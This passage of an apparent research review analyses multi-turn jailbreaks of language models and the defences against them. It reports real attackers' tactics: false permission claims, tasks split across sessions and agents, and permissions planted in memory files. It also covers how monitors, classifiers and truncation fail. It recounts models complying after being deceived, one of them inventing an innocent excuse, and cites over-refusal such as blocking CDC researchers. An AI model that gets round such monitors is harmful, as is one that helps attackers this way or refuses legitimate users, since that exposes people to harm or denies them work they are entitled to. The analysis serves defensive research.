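The effects of judge and budget add up. Foot-in-the-Door's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 71.1% with the larger budget and its own judge to 7.6% with the smaller budget and all three judges. Under those stricter conditions, X-Teaming did best on GPT-5, at 25.2%, and Crescendo did best on the other three models tested. A published rate therefore means little unless the reader knows the budget and the judge. Even then, it is most useful for comparing models or attacks within one study.

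### What do real attackers do?

These experiments show what an automated attacker can achieve, but not what people try in practice. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published some direct evidence of what people try in *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026). AI coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex keep logs on the user's computer, and Talos had collected many of these logs from malicious users.

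Talos found that most of the time, the user claimed to have permission, for example by saying they owned the equipment, and the model complied. Others described their work as a security competition or said a company had invited them to look for flaws. Many split a risky project across several sessions and files. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks.

One user with little understanding of programming asked for a tool to flood their own network with traffic, supposedly to test its defences. The model asked about the target and then built the tool. As the conversation continued and the real purpose became clearer, the model objected more and more strongly, even though the user kept insisting that the targets were their own machines. The growing history made the model more careful, as a developer would want, but by then it had already delivered the basic functions, and the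 user appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs.

In another case, the operator of a bulk-mail scheme gave instructions as short as "u do it" and left the model to work out the rest. A message cap would not have affected such instructions. The model at first called the plan "phishing-adjacent" and kept objecting when the operator argued about the law. Then the operator claimed the recipients had once been members of the service. The model accepted this without evidence and concluded that "the ethical question evaporates". It also made up an innocent explanation for file names that suggested the addresses came from other companies.

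This looks more like a helpful model believing a lie than a model taking on a bad persona. The claim raised $p_+$, the chance that the well-behaved component would help, and did not need to raise the weight of the ill-behaved component. A lie of this kind can work in one short message.

Splitting work across sessions also falls outside the theory of Wolf and colleagues. Each session has its own history, so the evidence never accumulates in one place, and the model doesn't have to change if every piece looks harmless by itself. In *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, Mascellino (2026) gives the example of Hephaestus, an attack toolkit whose operators divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents so that none had the whole objective.

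Other users carried text from one session to the next by writing blanket permission into memory files that the model would read later. Starting a new chat removes the old conversation, but it doesn't restore the model's original behaviour if the new chat loads a file like this.

The logs don't provide a success rate. They come from people careless enough to leave them behind, and someone who gave up after the first refusal would have left little for Talos to find. Most of these users were also using coding agents, which can act on a computer, so their experience may not apply to ordinary chats. A user can also get a task done after a model refuses it, as one did by switching to an uncensored model.

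An attack success rate counts harmful answers but not refusals of legitimate users who ask dangerous questions, so a low rate can come from refusing those users too. Constantin reports that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons after an upgrade in the summer of 2025, and that biology experts judged some of the replies "dangerously accurate". The same article describes Claude blocking researchers from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak.

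### Long conversations without an attacker

Safeguards can also weaken when nobody is trying to get past them. OpenAI acknowledged this in August 2025, in the statement about suicidal users described in the first section. Later measurements by Lu and colleagues and in *ContextEcho* support this concern but show that drift depends on the model and the kind of conversation.

The attack rates above don't apply to these users. An attacker retries, rewords and keeps the best result, whereas someone in distress usually has a single conversation and isn't trying to get anything forbidden. The rate per conversation should therefore be much lower, but so many people use chatbots that a low rate could still affect many of them. If one long conversation in 10,000 were harmful, ten million would include a thousand harmful ones.

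The success rate against current models is unknown. Drift studies mostly measure how far a model moves from its usual behaviour, and many of these changes are harmless. Johnson and Huo counted undesirable replies in real chats, but the chats were all from people who had reported harm, so the frequency in their data would greatly overstate the risk to a typical user. Estimating that risk would require a random sample of long conversations, with the same judge rating early and late replies.

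## Which defences follow from the analysis, and do they work?

A defender can change many of the same quantities as the user. An operator can limit what the model reads or add protective text, and a developer can change the model itself. Either can also run a separate monitor that blocks bad replies, but the theory does not cover monitors.

### Caps on messages and turns

A cap on message length fails on its own if it is above the minimum length in Theorem 3, and that minimum doesn't depend on how well aligned the model is. A cap on turns limits how many small gains the user can add up, so the two caps work better together than separately. Suppose a misaligning text needs 20 sentences, the model answers in one sentence, and each reply cancels 1.5 of the user's sentences. If messages are capped at three sentences, the user needs 13 turns (ignoring margins and trigger sentences). If the operator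 also ends every chat after five turns, the user gets only 9 of the 20 sentences needed.

In February 2023, after long chats with its Bing chatbot turned hostile, Microsoft limited each session to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day. A user who reached the session limit had to start again with an empty history. Microsoft said most people found their answer within five turns, which suggests the limit rarely interrupted them. Microsoft still raised the session limit to six turns within days and kept raising it over the following months.

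Turn caps are a suitable defence against this kind of drift, because users who aren't trying to misalign the model have no reason to resume where the last chat stopped. Caps do less against attackers, who can open another chat and may need only a few turns. In the October tests by Wei and colleagues, X-Teaming succeeded within five turns on about one request in seven even against the most resistant model, though its messages could be any length.

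### Forgetting the start of the conversation

An operator can instead let the chat continue but give the model only the latest part of it. This truncation removes protective replies as well as harmful evidence. In the earlier example, the total starts at −3, each sentence from the user adds 1 and each one-sentence reply subtracts 1.5. If every message is one sentence long, the total after 20 turns and one more message is −12. If the model reads only the last two turns and the new message, the total is −3. The user still hasn't succeeded, but the model has lost most of the resistance it had built up.

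With two-sentence messages, the user gains half a point per turn. A new message is enough to bring the total to zero when two earlier turns are still in context, but with only one the total is −0.5. Truncation would therefore have to keep at most one earlier turn to stop this user, which would make the model of little use for most long tasks.

Real attacks also seem to need little history. In replays by Wei and colleagues, about half the user's messages were enough to reproduce a success, so removing the first half of a chat would often leave the attack intact. When they gave failed ActorBreaker attacks more turns, the success rate rose by an average of 14.2 percentage points with the full history and 19.2 with a shortened one. But they chose each cut after testing which messages still worked, whereas an operator would cut at a fixed point and might remove something the attack needs.

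Truncation does the most damage when the model refused early in the chat and made concessions later, because only the concessions remain. A short history also makes it harder to recover from a lapse, since a few bad replies can fill it.

A summary could keep the refusals and drop the rest, but the model's behaviour would then depend on what the summary leaves out. For example, "The user asked how Shakespeare's characters insult each other, and the assistant explained" leaves out what the questions were leading to and any sign of resistance. A partial clean-up may not be enough either, since removing only some of the user's pressure didn't restore normal behaviour in Shnaidman's experiments.

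### Reminders and longer replies

By Theorem 2, a protective system prompt supplies a fixed amount of evidence, which enough text can outweigh. A reminder repeated in every turn would keep pace with the user. If each reminder has $r$ sentences that count as much as those of an aligned reply, the minimum message length covered by Theorem 3 rises to

$$\frac{\beta'}{\beta}\,(|a|+r)+1$$

With one-sentence replies and β′/β at 1.5, a two-sentence reminder raises the minimum from 2.5 sentences to 5.5.

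This calculation treats every reminder as new evidence about who is writing, which is doubtful. An automatic reminder appears after every message, whether the replies so far have been polite or rude. If it is equally likely under both components, it leaves the log-odds unchanged. When reminders do work, it is probably more because training gives an operator's instructions special weight, which the theory does not include. The benefits measured so far are modest: a delay of about one sentence for Llama 2, and mixed results in the tests by Dongre and colleagues.

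Making aligned replies longer is a poor defence in practice, although Theorem 3 also implies that it protects a model, because the user has to offset every sentence. The tenth sentence of a refusal is easy to predict from the first nine under either component, so it adds little evidence. A long helpful answer to an innocent question also adds little, and in Crescendo the user builds the next request on such answers. Jordan also found that an earlier refusal made some models more compliant, so longer refusals might backfire on those models.

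### Can training remove the bad behaviour entirely?

Lowering α only lengthens the attack (Theorem 1), because every sentence from the user multiplies the odds of bad behaviour. Wolf and colleagues therefore conclude that training must remove a behaviour altogether to stop prompts from eliciting it.

α can be exactly zero, even though a language model gives every text some probability. In the earlier toy model, which wrote insults at a fixed rate of 1%, an author who wrote only insults had to have an α of zero. The same is true of an always-rude author in any model whose next sentence is polite at least 10% of the time, whatever it has read, because long runs of rude sentences become too improbable for α to be above zero.

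Such a model still isn't safe. It could be rude nine times out of ten, and it could contain an author who behaves that way. Theorem 1 might apply to that author with a slightly milder γ. Protection requires the chance of a polite sentence to stay close to 100% after every possible text, and no test can cover every text. The toy models of Arora and colleagues began to lose a behaviour after enough further training, but they were small and learned from only five sources.

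The training examples also matter. Circuit breakers were trained on single exchanges, and Crescendo still succeeded against them more than half the time. Training on whole conversations would include harmful requests that follow many harmless turns. But Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, doubt that a fixed training set can cover every route an attacker might take while adapting to the model's replies.

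Consistency training works on β instead of α. Developers train the model to answer a request surrounded by manipulative text as it would answer the same request alone. If this worked perfectly, the surrounding text would carry no evidence, β would be zero, and no amount of text would be enough to change the answer. But the right reply often depends on the history. "Make that one ruder" means nothing by itself, so there is no standalone reply for the model to match. A request that looks ordinary may also deserve a refusal because of what the user said earlier. Consistency training therefore suits a recognisable forbidden request with a long preamble much better than a Crescendo conversation.

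### Keeping the model near its usual persona

Wolf and colleagues set aside methods that alter a model's internal activity as it runs, partly because nobody knew how much usefulness they would cost. Lu and colleagues have since measured this for a method called activation capping. At selected layers, they take the model's internal activity $h$ and measure how far it lies along the direction $v$ that points towards the default assistant. If this value is below a threshold τ, they raise it to τ:

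$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

If τ is 5, the method raises a measured value of 3 to 5 and leaves a value of 7 unchanged. It therefore has no effect while the model behaves as it usually does.

They set τ near the average value for ordinary assistant replies and capped 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B and 8 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B. On 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assigned the model a persona, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the overall score on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In a related experiment, they pushed the models towards the assistant all the time. Refusals rose only slightly, because the models usually addressed the question harmlessly instead.

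After a 60% reduction from capping, a model that had complied with 80% of these prompts would still comply with about a third of them. Lu and colleagues also picked the best of many settings using this kind of prompt and these tests, so the result probably overstates how well capping works. Each prompt set the persona and asked a single question, so the only evidence for longer conversations is individual case studies.

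In the theory, capping is like putting a ceiling on $w$, the weight of the ill-behaved component. Suppose the ceiling is 20%, and the ill-behaved component gives bad replies 70% of the time and the well-behaved one 2%. Bad replies then can't exceed about 16%, however much text the user adds. If the history also raises the well-behaved component's rate to 60%, the limit rises to 62%. Capping should therefore work better against a change of persona than against a series of reasonable-looking requests.

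### Why choosing the best of several replies isn't enough

An operator can have the model write several replies and show the user only the best-behaved one. Theorem 4 of Wolf and colleagues shows that this doesn't guarantee alignment either. If each of ten replies has a 50% chance of being bad, all ten will be bad only about once in a thousand attempts. Once enough text has raised each reply's chance to 99%, all ten will be bad about 90% of the time, and the operator will have paid for ten replies to show one. A monitor avoids this problem because it can reject every reply.

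### Classifiers that read the reply in context

Anthropic's first system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The developers trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written description of permitted and forbidden content. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could get past the pair when the harm was hard to recognise in either the input or the output alone. (This came at a price. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of hard science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%.)

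They replaced the two classifiers with one that judges each part of a reply together with the conversation that led to it. This took 50% more compute, so they added a lighter first stage that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the activity that Claude already produces while writing, and it passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

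Paid testers tried to find one method that would get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A failure of the defence counted as serious if a method got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative running cost | Serious failures | Share of real traffic refused |
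|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version clearly uses less compute, but whether it is safer is less certain because there were so few failures. If the final version were no safer than the first, testers would still find at most one serious failure in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. Nobody found a method that got the final version to answer all eight questions. Experts working outside the paid programme found such methods for the two-stage version, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

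A refusal rate of 0.05% is one query in 2,000. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the false-alarm rate is at most 0.05%. The original system refused 0.38% of traffic and added 23% to the compute required. Refusal rates this low are possible partly because the classifiers are built to detect a narrow set of dangerous subjects. Rudeness or manipulation would be much harder to define as a target.

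### How much history should a monitor use?

A monitor that reads whole conversations has to pick out a few important messages from many harmless ones. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that first turns each message into a short numerical summary, then compares the summaries and looks back at particular words where necessary. Encoding 24 messages of 256 tokens each separately requires about a twenty-fourth as many comparisons between tokens as reading them as one text.

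On 14,038 test conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the safe conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, used as a detector, caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. The specialised detector had an advantage because it had trained on 98,626 labelled conversations, some from the same collections as the test conversations, though no conversation appeared in both sets. When the researchers replaced its comparison stage with a plain average of the summaries, detection fell to 75.6% and false alarms rose to 4.6%, so the relations between messages contain useful evidence that averaging loses.

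The detector keeps only the latest 24 messages, or 12 turns, and the first 256 tokens of each. Like a truncated history, it therefore omits earlier messages, and it cuts off long replies, which can run well past 256 tokens.

A false-alarm rate of 2.8% is also high for everyday use. Jailbreaks made up 42% of the test conversations, but they are surely much rarer among ordinary users. If one conversation in 1,000 is a jailbreak, in a million conversations the detector would catch 921 jailbreaks and flag about 28,000 innocent conversations, so only 3% of its alarms would be correct.

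Real conversations may also be harder to classify than the ones used to test a detector. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) studied GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts. GradSafe adds the word "Sure" after a prompt and calculates the gradient, which shows how the model's weights would have to change to make that word more likely. Unsafe prompts tend to produce gradients in a similar direction, so GradSafe treats a gradient close to that direction as a warning.

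Sheta and colleagues applied this to groups of consecutive user messages and kept the highest score in each conversation. Using 537 jailbreaks written by people, they measured the chance that a random jailbreak would score higher than a random innocent conversation (0.5 is guessing). With groups of three messages, that chance was 0.98 when another language model had written the innocent conversations, but 0.76 when they were real chats. A threshold that wrongly flagged 8.7% of the artificial conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Some of the real chats contained jailbreak-like text, which may explain a few of these flags but hardly most of them.

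The next table shows how the result against real chats depended on the number of messages scored together, the attack and the model.

| User messages scored together | Human jailbreaks, Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | Human jailbreaks, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Three | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

This detector rated successful Crescendo conversations of three or more messages as more innocent than real innocent ones. It reads only the user's messages, and in Crescendo the harmful text is mostly in the model's replies. Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier, did even worse on Crescendo when given only the user's messages, though its developers designed it to read replies too.

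Sheta and colleagues attribute the decline in the first column to dilution, because harmless messages shift the combined gradient away from the unsafe direction. That would fit the poor result Hu and colleagues got from plain averaging. It doesn't explain the Qwen result, where using all the messages worked slightly better than using one. At least for Llama, extra history seems to help only a monitor that can identify the relevant parts.

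### Learning when to intervene

A monitor that acts during a conversation also has to judge it before it ends. A jailbreak and an innocent chat may begin with the same ten messages. If developers label every part of the jailbreak as harmful, ordinary training teaches the monitor to rate that shared beginning as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by training their monitor, a probe, with most weight on the points where it is most confident of harm. The probe can then treat the beginning as harmless and still learn to react later. They also average the probe's score over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm.

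TurnGate, another monitor, decides at every turn whether to let the conversation continue. Its developers trained it with rewards, and each decision got credit for its own reward and all later ones. Wei and colleagues tested whether such a long view was necessary by limiting the credit to the next $K$ turns:

$$A_i^{(K)} = \sum_{j=i}^{\min(i+K,\,T)} r_j$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward at turn $j$ and $T$ is the last turn. With $K = 0$, each decision gets credit only for its own reward. At TurnGate's original alarm threshold, versions with larger values of $K$ generally did better. But with the best threshold for each version, chosen on separate data, they performed almost equally. The standard deviation of their F1 scores, which penalise both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.16 percentage points.

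The result means that developers can train a monitor without tracing the consequences of each decision through many later turns. A monitor may still need the history, since every version tested read the whole conversation. The result also shows how much a badly chosen threshold can distort a comparison between monitors.

### A monitor without extra training

THRD, by Ma and colleagues, uses existing language models to rate risk as the conversation goes on. It scores the latest message from 1 to 5, checks the history for signs of escalation, and judges whether the previous reply could have helped someone cause harm. It then combines these as

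$$F = R + \left(1-\frac{R-1}{4}\right)H$$

where $R$ is the score for the latest message and $H$ combines the warnings from the history and the previous reply. A harmless-looking message with $R$ = 1 gets the full historical risk added to it, while a message with $R$ = 5 is alarming enough by itself. Three scores in a row that don't fall add a further penalty. A high total leads to a refusal, and after one refusal THRD refuses everything else in the chat.

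THRD cut X-Teaming's success rate on HarmBench requests from 100% to 4.0% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 86.7% to 1.6% on Llama 3 8B. Without the check for escalation across the conversation history, the rate on Llama was 26.1%. THRD intervened on the opening message in only 18% of attacks on Qwen and 29% on Llama, but it caught nearly all the attacks by the third turn. The attacks weren't designed to evade THRD, and ones that were would probably succeed more often.

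The checks have considerable drawbacks. They took about 15 seconds per turn on Qwen and 22 on Llama, on a single graphics card. On a set of safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process, refusals rose from 9.6% to 12.4% on Qwen and from 16.0% to 18.8% on Llama.

Those tests used single questions, so they don't measure the effect of THRD's rule of refusing everything after one alarm. If THRD wrongly refused 2.8% of such questions, independently each time, about a quarter of innocent users who asked ten of them would be refused for the rest of the chat. Removing the rule raised X-Teaming's success rate on Llama only to 5.2%. For a general chatbot, that increase may be better than refusing so many innocent users.

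### What one session doesn't reveal

Li and colleagues distinguish monitors by their observation scope, meaning how much of a user's activity they can examine together. A monitor limited to one turn can miss gradual escalation, and a session-level monitor can miss a task split across several sessions. Suppose someone wants a cruel poem about a coworker and asks for one mildly unflattering line in each of ten chats. The user assembles the poem elsewhere, so even a monitor that read each chat perfectly, but separately, would find only a mild request.

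A similar problem arises when the user explores several versions of the same conversation. Each version may look ordinary, even though the pattern of attempts and restarts reveals the user's goal. A monitor can detect this pattern only if it recognises that the versions are related. Li and colleagues base these conclusions on an analysis of how the attacks work. They ran no experiments on split sessions or branching conversations because they found no implementations suited to controlled tests, so it is unknown how well a monitor could link such sessions.

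Linking sessions would require the operator to store conversations and connect them to a person, which many users would reasonably object to. It could also produce many more false alarms. Thirty sessions form 435 pairs. If a monitor checked every pair with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% and its errors were independent, about a fifth of innocent users with 30 sessions would trigger at least one alarm. The monitor would still miss a user who spread the work over several accounts it couldn't connect, or over chatbots run by different companies.
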